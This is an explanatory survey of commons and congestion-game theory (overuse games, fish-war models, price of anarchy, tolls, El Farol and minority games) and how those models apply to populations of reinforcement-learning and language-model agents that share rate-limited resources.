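# How populations of learning AI agents use shared resources: commons and congestion models

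## Two kinds of shared resource and two kinds of learning agent

A common-pool resource is one that many users can draw on, where whatever one user takes is no longer available to the others. Fisheries, pastures and groundwater are the textbook cases. Roads, wireless channels, electricity reserves and computing services have the same property, and AI agents have begun to use some of them on people's behalf. Two families of models describe what happens when every user acts in its own interest. The tragedy of the commons, which Garrett Hardin made famous in 1968, describes users depleting a resource over time, while congestion games describe users making a resource worse for each other by using it at the same time. Both are decades older than today's AI agents, so how far they apply to those agents is an empirical question.

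*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that could be modelled as either a commons or a congestion problem. Many AI assistants, each working for a different user, send requests to the same online service, which limits how fast it answers. Each assistant can consume aggressively for its own user or hold back to keep the service available. If too many consume aggressively, the service slows down for everyone. The assistants do not know who the others are and cannot negotiate. Decisions come too fast for users to approve each one, so users set a general policy and the assistants make the individual decisions.

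Such a limit usually caps the number of requests or tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write) per minute. A program that hits the cap gets an error and tries again later. Ideally, the delay grows with each failure and is partly random, so that programs that failed together do not all retry together. *HiveMind* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of eleven coding agents failed mid-task on a service that could have handled all eleven in turn.

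### Stock and capacity

Under a plain per-minute limit, heavy use by the assistants now does not leave less for later, because the full allowance returns each minute. Such a service has a fixed capacity, meaning that it serves a set amount in each round regardless of past use. A round in which demand exceeds that amount is an overload.

A renewable stock, by contrast, regrows from what its users leave. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) simulates a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month five fishers take their catch, and then the remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the five take 50 tons between them, the other 50 double and refill the lake, so they can take the same catch every month. If they take 60 tons, the remaining 40 grow back only to 80. A second catch of 60 leaves 20, which grow to 40, and in the third month the fishers empty the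 lake trying to take 60 again. They have landed 160 tons, whereas a group taking 50 a month would have landed 600 in a year. If the simulated stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses and never recovers.

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, make the same point in terms of stock and flow. Users harvest the flow (this month's new fish), but the size of the flow depends on the stock (the fish already in the lake), so overharvesting leaves everyone less to harvest later.

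*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) has the simplest model of fixed capacity. In each round, each of N agents decides whether to ask for one of C available units. The capacity ratio, C/N, is the share of agents that the resource can serve at once. If requests exceed C, everyone who asked loses. The penalty for crowding is milder in other models. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulates servers that keep working at full capacity when overloaded and accept jobs at random. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) uses a road on which every driver gets through, but each extra car adds 1.6 minutes to everyone's trip when there are 50 drivers in the game.

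Fish left in a depleted lake breed, so its users do better as a group if they all take less. An unused slot on a server is gone when the round ends, so if all the users hold back, they waste the server's whole capacity. The group does better if some go ahead while others wait or go elsewhere.

The same hardware can be either kind of resource. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) count rate-limited infrastructure among the resources that persist over time wherever present use changes later availability. This would happen if, for instance, an operator cut everyone's quota after a week of heavy traffic. Even where capacity stays constant, demand can carry over. In the two-server simulation, a rejected job must be retried before its deadline, so crowding in one round adds to demand in the next.

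### A game for two assistants

In game theory, an agent is anything that selects actions according to a strategy. Willis and colleagues note that the word is now used more narrowly and tends to mean a language model with tools attached. A strategy is the complete rule an agent follows, such as "hold back unless the service was idle in the last hour"; researchers in reinforcement learning call it a policy. A payoff is what the agent gets, given what everyone did.

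Suppose two assistants share a service and each can hold back or press. The invented numbers below show how many jobs each finishes in an hour, with assistant 1's figure first.

| | Assistant 2 holds back | Assistant 2 presses |
|---|---|---|
| **Assistant 1 holds back** | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| **Assistant 1 presses** | 8, 2 | 3, 3 |

If assistant 2 holds back, assistant 1 finishes 8 jobs by pressing and 6 by holding back. If assistant 2 presses, assistant 1 finishes 3 by pressing and 2 by holding back. Assistant 1 does better by pressing in both cases. The same is true for assistant 2, so both press and finish 3 jobs each. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. The social optimum is the set of choices with the highest total payoff. Here, that is for both to hold back and finish 12 jobs in total, twice as many as at equilibrium. This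 pattern is called the Prisoner's Dilemma. When agents want to minimize a quantity such as travel time, theorists divide the total at the worst equilibrium by the lowest possible total and call the ratio the price of anarchy.

The game changes if the service nearly stalls when both assistants press, so that each finishes only 1 job, while the other payoffs stay the same. When one assistant presses, the other now does better by holding back, which earns it 2. The game has two equilibria in which one assistant presses and the other holds back, and each assistant would rather be the one that presses. It also has a mixed-strategy equilibrium, in which each assistant chooses at random and presses with probability 2/3. Neither can then do better by changing its strategy alone, and each finishes 3.3 jobs on average. Competition for a scarce fixed capacity often has this structure. The agents face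 the same situation but have to act differently, and they have no rule for deciding which goes first.

### What changes when an agent learns

A reinforcement learner changes its policy according to the rewards it collects. In the game that Perolat and colleagues designed, agents gather apples that regrow faster where more apples remain. Each agent sees a small window of the map and keeps an estimate, Q(o, a), of the future reward from taking action a when it observes o. A neural network stores these estimates. As the agent gathers experience, training pulls the estimate towards

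r + γ · max Q(o′, b),

where r is the reward it received, o′ is what it observes next, the maximum runs over the possible next actions b, and γ is a factor that discounts later rewards. Most of the time the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. With a small probability it tries a random one, since it would otherwise never find out about actions it had written off early. After 1,000 steps the episode ends, the map resets and another episode begins. The process is slow: the group's behaviour changed character at around episode 900 and again at around episode 1,500.

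These agents are independent learners, meaning each learns from its own rewards and treats the others as part of the environment. That environment keeps changing because the others are learning too. The algorithm comes from work on single agents, and its assumption that the same action in the same state will keep having the same consequences no longer holds.

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model reads a description of the situation and chooses an action. The model has already learned, mostly from text, and its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) usually stay fixed during the game while the prompt changes. In the road game of Ezaki and colleagues, each prompt contained the rules, the agent's own road and travel time on the previous five days, and, in most conditions, a public message for the day. Mori and Johnson showed their agents the attendance for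 the last five to ten rounds. Agents cannot see anything older unless the researchers keep it in some form. For example, *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025) covers agents that receive the full chat record and agents that receive a summary of their past interactions.

The two literatures use "learning" differently. In reinforcement learning, rewards over many episodes lastingly change an agent's policy. A language-model agent usually keeps the same model and behaves differently because its history has changed, so deleting the history undoes the learning.

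This difference matters for theory because theorems about whether learners reach an equilibrium assume a particular update rule, and nobody has written down such a rule for a language model reading its prompt. The two kinds of agent can also behave differently. Ezaki and colleagues ran their road game with agents built on a GPT model and, separately, with simulated drivers that update travel-time estimates from experience. Publishing the previous day's travel times made the GPT agents switch roads less and spread out more evenly, but it made the simulated drivers swing from one road to the other. The experiment compared only one model with one learning rule, but that is reason enough not to assume that a result about one kind of agent holds for the other.

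Populations of the two kinds of agent also start out differently. Each independent reinforcement learner builds its own estimates from its own experience. Ezaki and colleagues stress in their work on servers that copies of one language model given the same prompt choose with the same probabilities, so if the model strongly favours one option, nearly all the copies pick it. A population is homogeneous if its agents share one model and one kind of instruction, and heterogeneous if they differ in model, instructions, memory or learning rule.

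Some studies use agents that fall between the two kinds. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, kept the weights of several small language models fixed and gave each agent a separate number between 0 and 1. At 1 the agent follows its model's forecast of whether there will be room, at 0 it does the opposite, and in some versions of the experiment the number adapts to reward. Willis and colleagues had each model write a strategy in plain words and then turn it into code. The code reacts to the history of the game but doesn't change during play. In their simulations of a whole population, hypothetical users adapt instead, by copying the model and general instruction of peers with higher payoffs.

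### Measuring how a group did

Total payoff is the sum of all the agents' payoffs. Totals from different games aren't directly comparable, so researchers rescale them. Willis and colleagues set the worst achievable total at 0 and the best at 1. Piatti and colleagues divide the catch by what the group could have caught by fishing at the sustainable rate for the whole period. The fishers who emptied the lake caught 160 tons out of a possible 600, or 27 percent.

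Survival time is the number of rounds a stock stays above its collapse level (three months in that example), and the survival rate is the share of runs that last to the end. Neither measure means much without the total payoff, because fishers who never caught anything would keep the stock above that level for all twelve months but earn nothing.

The overload rate, the share of rounds in which demand exceeds a fixed capacity, has the same weakness, because it is zero if agents never ask for the resource. It also needs a baseline. Suppose three agents compete for one unit and each independently asks with probability one third, so that expected demand equals capacity. Mori and Johnson calculate that more than one agent will ask in 7 rounds out of 27, or 25.9 percent, and that nobody will ask in another 8. An overload rate much higher than 25.9 percent in that game suggests that the agents ask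 too often or that their choices coincide more than they would by chance.

For inequality between agents, both Perolat and colleagues and Piatti and colleagues start from the Gini coefficient, which compares every pair of agents:

Gini = Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N · Σᵢ Rᵢ),

where Rᵢ is the total that agent i received. They report equality, which is 1 minus this figure. If one assistant finishes 8 jobs and the other 2, the coefficient is 12/40, or 0.3, and equality is 0.7. With two agents the coefficient cannot exceed 0.5 even if one takes everything, so scores from very small groups look milder than they are. Mori and Johnson add the longest run of rounds that an agent goes without being served, which matters if the agent controls something that cannot wait.

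That leaves two distances, which are easy to confuse. Distance from equilibrium is how much an agent could gain by switching alone. Distance from the optimum is how much the group loses compared with the best it could do. In the first version of the assistants' game, two assistants that both press are at equilibrium but 6 jobs short of the optimum. In the road game of Ezaki and colleagues, each of two roads takes 20 + 80n/N minutes when n of the N drivers use it, and an even split is both an equilibrium and the optimum, at 60 minutes for everyone. With 47 of 50 drivers on one road, each of the 47 needs 95.2 minutes and could cut that to 26.4 by switching alone, while the average over all 50 is 91. That group is far from both equilibrium and the optimum, and well-informed self-interest cannot explain its state, because any of the 47 would do better by moving.

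How much such numbers can establish depends on where they come from. A proof holds for every case that meets its assumptions, but it doesn't show whether real agents meet them. A simulation shows what a given set of rules can produce. Willis and colleagues offer theirs as a sign of risks and of differences between models, not as a forecast. A controlled experiment, where researchers change one thing and keep the rest constant, can identify a cause, though only for the models and prompts they used. Observing deployed systems can establish that something happens outside the laboratory, but usually not why.

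## Theory: why separate users overuse a renewable stock

Economists had explained overfishing before Hardin named the problem. Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, argued that most of what people call depletion or overexploitation reflects the fact that the resources of the sea "yield no economic rent". Rent is the value of the catch minus the cost of boats, fuel and labour. The sole owner of a fishing ground would send out another boat only if it added more to the value of the total catch than it cost. On a ground open to anyone, newcomers consider only what their own boat will land, which is the average catch per boat. Boats keep arriving until the value of the average catch just covers the cost of a boat, which leaves no rent.

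Hardin made a similar argument about a pasture. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds from it, while all the herdsmen share the damage from overgrazing, so every herdsman keeps adding animals. Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) point out that Hardin credited the idea to Lloyd's lectures from the 1830s but did not mention Gordon. Karpoff (2021) calls Hardin's essay "conceptually flawed". Hardin blamed free will in a world of limited carrying capacity and proposed coercive policies as a remedy, whereas earlier work, including Gordon's paper, had analysed the problem in terms of property rights.

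*Sustainability and Common-Pool Resources* adds that the dilemma also depends on how hard it is to keep users out. On a large pasture with few animals, each herd leaves plenty for the others. As the herds grow, each leaves less, so a resource can become a common-pool resource just because more users arrive.

### The overuse game

Elinor Ostrom, Roy Gardner and James Walker studied the problem in *Rules, Games, and Common-Pool Resources* (1994) with a game simple enough to play in a laboratory. Suppose n users draw on a resource, one of them takes x units, and together they take X. After costs, each unit yields A − bX, where A is roughly what the first unit would yield and b is the amount by which each further unit lowers the yield of every unit.

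The group earns X(A − bX), which is highest at X = A/(2b). This maximum, A²/(4b), is the possible surplus.

A single user considers only its own earnings, x(A − bX). Taking slightly more brings in A − bX per unit but also costs the user b on each of the x units it already takes, so it stops where

A − bX = bx.

The user ignores the loss of b on each unit that the others take. All the users face the same condition, so they all take the same amount. Putting X = nx into the condition gives the Nash equilibrium:

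x = A/((n + 1)b) and X = nA/((n + 1)b).

Each unit then yields A/(n + 1), and the group keeps a share 4n/(n + 1)² of the possible surplus. With A = 60 and b = 1, the figures are:

| Users | Total use | Yield per unit | Earnings per user | Share of possible surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 900 | 100% |
| 2 | 40 | 20 | 400 | 89% |
| 4 | 48 | 12 | 144 | 64% |
| 10 | 54.5 | 5.5 | 29.8 | 33% |

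Four users could each take 7.5 units and earn 225, instead of taking 12 and earning 144. But if they agreed to do that, any one of them could gain 21.5 by taking an extra unit, and the other three would lose a total of 22.5. A user who cheated would earn the most, about 352, by taking 18.75 units. As the number of users grows, total use approaches A/b, twice the optimum, and the surplus shrinks to zero, as in Gordon's open fishing ground.

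### Maximum sustainable yield

The game has a single round and no fish that breed, but it also describes a fishery that has settled into a steady state. *Analyzing a Complex Game for the South China Sea Fishing Dispute* (2021) gives the standard equation, known as the Gordon–Schaefer model. In slightly different letters, a stock S changes at the rate

rS(1 − S/Z) − qSF,

where r is the natural growth rate, Z is the largest stock the waters can support, F is the amount of fishing, and q is the share of the stock that one unit of fishing catches. Growth is slow when few fish are left to breed and slow again when the waters are nearly full. It is fastest at half the maximum stock, where it adds rZ/4 per period. This is the maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch that users can take forever. In the lake of Piatti and colleagues, it is 50 tons a month.

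In a steady state the catch equals the growth, so the stock is Z(1 − qF/r). Each unit of fishing therefore lands qZ(1 − qF/r), which falls linearly as total fishing rises. This is the yield formula of the overuse game, with F in place of X. *Spatial ecology, optimal control and game theoretical fishing problems* (2022) covers a version in which the waters can hold a stock of 1. The maximum sustainable yield is then 1/4, and the equilibrium catch tends to zero as the number of users grows. If fishing costs nothing and r and q are both 1, n users who fish at constant rates catch a total of n/(n + 1)² at equilibrium and keep the stock at 1/(n + 1). Ten users would catch a third of the maximum sustainable yield from a stock at 9 percent of its natural size.

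The social optimum differs from the maximum sustainable yield. The cost of fishing lowers A but leaves b unchanged, so a sole owner fishes less than would maximize the catch and keeps more than half the natural stock in the water.

### The Great Fish War

Users in these models choose once and stick to their choice. Levhari and Mirman (1980), in *The Great Fish War*, let them respond to the stock as it changes. Two countries fish the same waters. Whatever they leave grows to

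next stock = (what is left)^α,

with α between 0 and 1 and units chosen so that an unfished stock settles at 1. A catch of c is worth log c to the country that lands it, so doubling a small catch is worth as much as doubling a large one. Each country discounts later catches by a factor β per period, as a reinforcement learner does with γ. A country reacts to the current stock of fish and not to what the other country did in the past.

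A sole owner would leave a share αβ of the stock in the water and catch the rest. Leaving 1 percent more fish raises the next stock by α percent, and the owner discounts the next period by a factor of β, so the owner leaves more fish when α or β is higher.

When two countries fish, each applies the same rule to whatever the other does not take. If each catches a share λ of the stock, each has 1 − λ to manage and leaves αβ of that:

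1 − 2λ = αβ(1 − λ).

Solving for λ shows that together they leave αβ/(2 − αβ), which matches the restatement of the model by Amir and Nannerup (2000), in *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction*. *Learning Parametric Closed-Loop Policies for Markov Potential Games* (2018) has the solution for n users. Each catches (1 − αβ)/(αβ + n(1 − αβ)) of the stock, which leaves

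αβ/(n − (n − 1)αβ).

If αβ is 0.45, a sole owner leaves 45 percent of the fish, two users leave 29 percent and ten leave about 8 percent. Each of the ten takes only 9 percent of the stock, compared with 35 percent for each of the two, but the ten take more in total.

The effect on later catches depends on how the fish grow. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.9, the maximum sustainable yield is 0.25 per period, from a stock of 0.5. Under a sole owner, the stock settles at 0.45 and provides 99 percent of that yield. With two users, it settles at 0.29 and they together catch 82 percent of the maximum yield. With ten, it settles at 0.08 and they together catch 28 percent. The sole owner falls slightly short of the maximum because of discounting, and the gap shrinks as β approaches 1.

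Amir and Nannerup found an exception. If both countries must announce all their future catches at the start and stick to them, in equilibrium they leave 45 percent, the same as a sole owner. In the original game, a country that leaves extra fish loses some of the benefit because the other country sees a larger stock and catches more. Under fixed plans the other country doesn't react, so the country that held back gets the whole benefit. Amir and Nannerup suggest that regulators could ask users for binding catch plans instead of negotiating quotas. This depends on predictable growth and on users having no other way to hurt each other, such as by driving down the price of fish. Commitment doesn't help in the overuse game, where each unit that one user takes immediately lowers the yield of everyone else's.

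### Overuse without collapse

The stock in the fish war never disappears, however many users there are. It settles at a positive level below the optimum (Akao and Sorger, 2012). The growth rule guarantees that the stock survives, because a small stock grows quickly. If α is 0.5, a stock at 1 percent of its natural size grows tenfold in one period if nobody harvests it. Some real stocks may instead collapse below a threshold, as the lake in Piatti and colleagues does below 5 tons.

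Overuse can also wipe out a stock that has no such threshold. Suppose the stock left after each period's harvest is multiplied by a constant a. A sole owner leaves a share β of the stock, and two users together leave β/(2 − β). With β = 0.9 and natural growth of 15 percent per period, the stock grows by 3.5 percent a period under the sole owner and shrinks by 6 percent under two users. Amir and Nannerup point out that this contrast arises when a is between 1/β and (2 − β)/β (their paper prints the two bounds in the wrong order). Above that range the stock grows even under two users, and below it the stock shrinks even under a sole owner, who prefers to catch the fish sooner. Ten users with the same β would run down a stock that would otherwise double every period.

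Separate users do not always overuse a stock. Dutta and Sundaram (1993), in *The Tragedy of the Commons?*, characterized all the equilibria in which users respond only to the current stock, in games like the fish war. They constructed an example in which users leave more fish than is optimal. The users' payoffs are still lower than they could be, as in every equilibrium of this kind, so a healthy stock does not prove that its users are managing it well.

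### Patience and repeated play

Users who meet repeatedly can also respond to what others did before. Suppose the four users of the overuse game play it every month. They agree to take 7.5 units each, and if anyone takes more, all four go back to 12 units for good. A cheat earns 352 instead of 225 in the first month but only 144 in every month after that. Keeping the agreement pays if β is at least 0.61. With n users the threshold is

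(n + 1)²/((n + 1)² + 4n),

or 0.53 for two users, 0.75 for ten and 0.96 for a hundred. Larger groups need more patience because each member's share of the optimum is smaller, which makes cheating relatively more attractive. The chance that there will be a next month counts too, since users who expect the game to end soon have little to lose from retaliation.

Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, applied such threats to the fish war. If αβ is 0.45, each of two countries that keep to the optimum catches 27.5 percent of the stock. A country that cheats does best by catching 40 percent, after which both go back to catching 35 percent of a smaller stock. Amir and Nannerup restate Cave's condition for the threat to work, but their printed formula has a sign error. Once that is corrected, the threat deters cheating if α is 0.5 and β is 0.9 but narrowly fails if α is 0.9 and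 β is 0.5. Without threats, the countries leave the same share of fish in both cases, because αβ is 0.45 in each.

The folk theorem generalizes this idea. In its basic form, it shows that sufficiently patient players of a repeated game can sustain cooperation by threatening to punish anyone who deviates. *Cooperation in the Commons with Unobservable Actions* credits Dutta with extending it to resource games in 1995. The theorem shows only that cooperation is possible. Ignoring history and overusing the stock forever is still an equilibrium, however patient the users are. The threat must also be credible. After someone cheats, everyone would gain from forgiving them and starting again, and a user who expects forgiveness has less reason to cooperate. Cave therefore also looked for agreements that would survive renegotiation.

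Threats may not keep many users cooperating in practice. In *Fishing as a Supergame*, Hannesson found that when fish move around freely, the number of users who can sustain cooperation is "not very high" at reasonable discount rates. The prospects for cooperation are better with migrating stocks whose growth depends on how much each user leaves behind.

Most of this research also assumes that everyone is equally patient, as Rettieva notes in *Cooperation in Bioresource Management Problems*. One impatient user can substantially reduce the stock that remains. This happens in the earlier fish war without threats, with α = 0.5, when one country has a β of 0.9 and the other has a β of 0.5. If each leaves its own αβ of what the other doesn't take, the impatient country catches 57 percent of the stock and the patient one 23 percent. Only 19 percent of the fish remain, compared with 29 percent when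 both are patient, even though the patient country has cut its catch by a third. Rettieva's simulations suggest that users with different discount factors can still both gain by bargaining over their catches, with the more patient one gaining more.

### Ostrom's reply to Hardin

Hardin's pasture is open to anyone, and his herdsmen never discuss its condition. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom collected cases of communities that had shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems for generations without ruining them. These communities decided who could use the resource and monitored its use, either themselves or through people accountable to them. They punished first offences lightly and repeated offences more severely. Most people bound by the rules could help change them.

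These arrangements address some of the weaknesses of threats. Retaliation requires somebody to notice the breach, and good rules can make breaches easy to notice. In some Spanish irrigation systems, farmers take water in turn, so the farmer who is next can see whether the current one runs over. Small penalties that grow with repetition are also easier to believe than a threat to abandon the agreement forever, which would punish the whole group for one member's mistake. Rettieva describes a mathematical counterpart, in which a central authority divides the fishing grounds between two users. If one overfishes, the authority shrinks that user's territory in proportion to the excess, so the other doesn't have to overfish in response.

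Ostrom, Walker and Gardner tested the effects of communication and fines in the laboratory in *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992). Groups of eight played a version of the overuse game for which the formula gives an equilibrium share of 39.5 percent of the possible surplus. Groups whose members could talk face to face kept much more of the surplus than groups that could not. On the usual assumptions, talking should make no difference, because promises that nobody enforces leave the payoffs unchanged. Letting members fine one another without communication helped little, because the fines and the fees for imposing them used up much of the gain. Groups that talked and then chose their own system of fines did best. These groups were small and their members could see each other, so the result may not carry over to large or anonymous populations, or to rules made by AI agents.

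### What the models assume about users

Users must know their payoffs to calculate the equilibrium. In the overuse game, a user needs to know A and b to work out how much to take, and in the fish war it needs to know α. If users misjudge how fast the stock regrows, they can overuse it even when they all want to preserve it.

The discount factor also has to stay constant over time. A user might accept an agreement because its β is 0.9 but later act impatiently, and a threat that should have restrained it may then fail.

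Selfishness is a less essential assumption. *Cooperation, Competition, and Common Pool Resources in Mean Field Games* (2025), for instance, models fisheries with very large populations that can include cooperative fishers or fishers with altruistic tendencies. But the models do assume that each user, whatever it wants, adjusts its choice to the others' choices. In the four-user game, a user should take 18.75 units if the other three take 22.5 in total, but only 12 if they take 36. An agent that always takes 12 units, perhaps because 12 seems like a normal amount, would match the equilibrium only by coincidence and would not adjust when the others changed how much they took.

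## Theory: how users crowd resources of limited capacity, and whether learning helps

In the overuse game, users choose how much to take from one resource. If several servers or roads can do the same job, users also choose between them, and congestion games describe that choice. Rosenthal (1973), in *A class of games possessing pure-strategy Nash equilibria*, introduced these games and proved that each has at least one equilibrium in which every agent picks one option without randomizing.

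In a congestion game, the cost of each resource depends only on how many agents use it. An agent chooses a resource, or a bundle of resources such as the links that make up a route, and its total cost is the sum of their costs. The fixed-capacity game of Mori and Johnson is a congestion game if staying out counts as a resource whose cost never changes.

### Rosenthal's potential

The proof rests on a single number, the potential. For each resource, take what it would cost with one user, with two users and so on up to the current number n, and add these costs together. Then add up the results for all resources:

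Φ = Σ [c(1) + c(2) + … + c(n)].

Suppose three agents choose between two servers, and each agent's delay equals the number of agents on its server. If all three pick the same server, each has a delay of 3, and the potential is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. If one of them moves to the empty server, its delay falls by 2, from 3 to 1, and the potential also falls by 2, from 6 to (1 + 2) + 1 = 4.

The two changes always match. When an agent moves, the sum for its old resource loses its last term, which equals the agent's old cost, and the sum for its new resource gains a term equal to the agent's new cost.

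There are only finitely many ways to arrange the agents, so some arrangement has the lowest potential. That arrangement is an equilibrium, because if any agent could gain by moving alone, its move would lower the potential further. In the example it is the 2:1 split, where an agent that left the busier server would still face a load of 2.

The potential differs from the total cost. The move from 3:0 to 2:1 lowered the total cost from 9 to 5, partly because it saved 1 for each of the two agents that stayed. The agent that moved had no reason to consider that saving. Agents that follow their own interest lower the potential, but they can end up in a state with low potential and a high total cost.

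The same argument shows how a group can reach an equilibrium. If agents move one at a time, and only when they gain, the potential falls with every move. No arrangement can occur twice, so the moves eventually stop, and they stop only at an equilibrium.

This fails when agents move at the same time. With all three on one server, each calculates that moving to the empty one would reduce the load it faces from 3 to 1, which would be right if the other two stayed where they were. But all three move, and each faces a load of 3 again. In the next round they all move back, and they can keep switching forever.

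The theorem also leaves open which agent gets a server to itself, since three agents can form a 2:1 split in six ways.

### How much selfish choices cost

In 1920, Arthur Pigou described a simple case of waste. In a version with round numbers, drivers can take a wide road, which always takes an hour, or a narrow road, which takes x hours when a share x of all drivers use it. The narrow road is never slower, so at equilibrium everyone takes it and spends an hour. If half the drivers took the wide road, their trips would still take an hour, and the other half would arrive in 30 minutes. The average trip would then take 45 minutes, the lowest average possible, so the price of anarchy is 4/3.

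It cannot be higher if there are very many small users and costs rise linearly with load. Roughgarden and Tardos proved this in 2002 for networks of any shape, as *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) recounts.

Dietrich Braess found in 1968 that adding a road can make everyone's trip slower. *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (Carissimo, Nagler and Nax, 2025) uses a version with two routes. "Up" starts with a narrow link, where the travel time equals the share of agents using it, and ends with a wide link, where the travel time is always 1. "Down" starts with a wide link and ends with a narrow one. Half the agents take each route, so everyone's travel time is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5.

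A new connection with no delay lets agents use both narrow links and skip the wide ones. The first agent to try this "cross" route has a delay of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so others follow. Once everyone has switched, each narrow link has a delay of 1 and each agent's total delay is 2. Going back to "up" or "down" would also mean a delay of 2, so nobody has a reason to leave, although simulated Q-learners on this network sometimes cycle instead of settling there. The social optimum is still 1.5, so the price of anarchy is again 4/3.

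Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026), in *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents*, calculated equilibria for a similar network with two starting points and 100 agents at each. The extra link raised the total cost from 300 to 400. In their model of a simplified Amsterdam metro, one completed extension lowered the total cost from 9,700 to 7,349, and a further one would lower it to 6,648. The equilibrium was optimal at every stage. Extra capacity does harm only in some networks, though Michailidis and colleagues cite observations of the paradox in New York, Boston and Seoul.

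When the number of agents is finite, the waste can be greater. Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, put the bound for linear costs at 5/2 in that case. Three agents and six servers are enough to reach it. Call the servers A1 to A3 and B1 to B3, and let each cost as much as its load. Each agent can run its job on its own pair or on a set of three:

| | Own pair | Set of three |
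|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1** | A1, B1 | A2, A3, B2 |
| **Agent 2** | A2, B2 | A3, A1, B3 |
| **Agent 3** | A3, B3 | A1, A2, B1 |

If all three agents use their own pairs, no server is shared and each agent has a total load of 2. If all three use the larger sets, every A server has two users and every B server has one, so each agent's total load is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. An agent that then switched back to its own pair would be the third user on its A server and the second on its B server. Its total load would still be 3 + 2 = 5, so it would gain nothing by switching. Both outcomes are equilibria, and the price of anarchy is based on the worse one.

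Larger populations often do better. Chotibut and colleagues consider an even number N of agents choosing between two servers, each with a cost equal to its load. In the worst equilibrium, every agent picks a server at random, and the loads are uneven. The price of anarchy is 1 + 1/N, which is 1.5 for two agents and 1.02 for fifty. The paper also cites work showing that the 4/3 bound on the price of anarchy applies to finite populations too, if they have enough agents.

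Selfish users of a renewable stock fare much worse than agents in a routing game. In the overuse game, the share of the possible surplus that users together obtain falls towards zero as their number grows. Part of the difference is that each agent in a routing game makes exactly one trip, however crowded the roads are. If assistants could send extra requests whenever they benefited from doing so, they would face the incentives of the overuse game.

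The bounds also depend on how steeply travel times rise with traffic. If the narrow road in Pigou's example takes x⁴ hours, everyone still uses it and spends an hour, but the average trip would be shortest, at 28 minutes, if only 67 percent of drivers used it. The price of anarchy is 2.15, and it grows without limit as the power increases.

These are worst cases. *When is selfish routing bad?* shows that under fairly general conditions the price of anarchy approaches 1 in both very light and very heavy traffic. Light traffic delays hardly anyone, and in heavy traffic no way of dividing users among routes avoids long delays, so selfish routing wastes time mainly in moderate traffic. The paper also cites an estimate for Singapore of between 1.11 and 1.22 for an upper bound on the price of anarchy.

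### Tolls

An operator can remove the waste by charging each user for the delay they cause others. On Pigou's narrow road, the drivers spend a total of x · x hours. A small increase in x adds time at the rate 2x, of which x is the new driver's own trip and the other x is the delay to everyone else on the road. If the toll is worth x hours, a driver's travel time and toll on the narrow road add up to 2x hours. This equals the one hour on the wide road when x is one half, which is the optimum.

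On the Braess network, the toll on each narrow link at the optimum is 0.5. "Up" and "down" then each cost 2, including the toll. "Cross" also costs 2, 1 in time and 1 in tolls, so agents no longer have a reason to prefer it. Each agent still bears a cost of 2, as it did without tolls, but 0.5 of that is now money. The agents are better off only if the operator returns that money or spends it on something they value.

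With few agents, the toll for using a resource with n users is

(n − 1) · [c(n) − c(n − 1)],

which is the number of other users times the extra cost that each of them bears. An agent that joins now pays exactly what it adds to the total, so the potential becomes the total cost, and the optimum is an equilibrium.

It may not be the only one. In the six-server game, agents stuck on the larger sets pay 5 plus 2 in tolls, while one that returned to its own pair would pay 5 plus 3. Tolls don't free this group, because two or more agents would have to move together to reach the better outcome.

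### When a shared forecast defeats itself

Agents can make a resource hard to use just by predicting its load in the same way. Brian Arthur's El Farol problem (1994), named after a bar in Santa Fe, addresses this. In the problem, people want to go to the bar only if it is less than, say, 60 percent full (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2025, *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*).

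If 100 such people all use the same method to forecast attendance, the forecast will be wrong because they all act on it. When they expect a crowd, nobody goes to the bar, and when they expect a quiet night, all 100 go. Better data or a better method would not help as long as everyone shared it and acted on it.

The game has pure equilibria, in which 59 people go and 41 stay at home, but people have no way of deciding who goes. If they all behave alike, the equilibrium is for each to go with a probability of 60 percent, as Bielawski and colleagues note. Attendance would then typically differ from its average by about five people, and the bar would be too full on about 54 percent of nights. People randomize only if going and staying at home are equally good on average, so at this equilibrium nobody is better off for having the bar.

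Arthur's simulated people held a variety of forecasts and kept revising them. According to Bielawski and colleagues, the simulated people's beliefs never settled, but average attendance reliably converged to the threshold. The size of the swings around that average depended heavily on the details of the simulation.

In 1997, Challet and Zhang's *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game* turned the problem into the minority game. An odd number of players each choose one of two sides, and those on the less popular side win. Each player has a few strategies for predicting the winning side from past results. *Evolution in Minority Games II. Games with Variable Strategy Spaces* describes the usual version, in which every player sees which side won each of the last m rounds. A strategy names a side for each possible record of those rounds. If m is 3, there are 2³ = 8 possible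 records, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible strategies.

In a game where each player picks one of two sides and the smaller side wins, at most 50 of 101 players can win. If all of them toss coins, 46 or 47 win on average. If 21 players instead share one strategy and always choose the same side, while the other 80 toss coins, the average falls to 40. The 80 independent players win about half the time. The 21 copies win only about one round in a hundred, even though their strategy could be a very good one for a single player, because together they nearly always make their side the majority.

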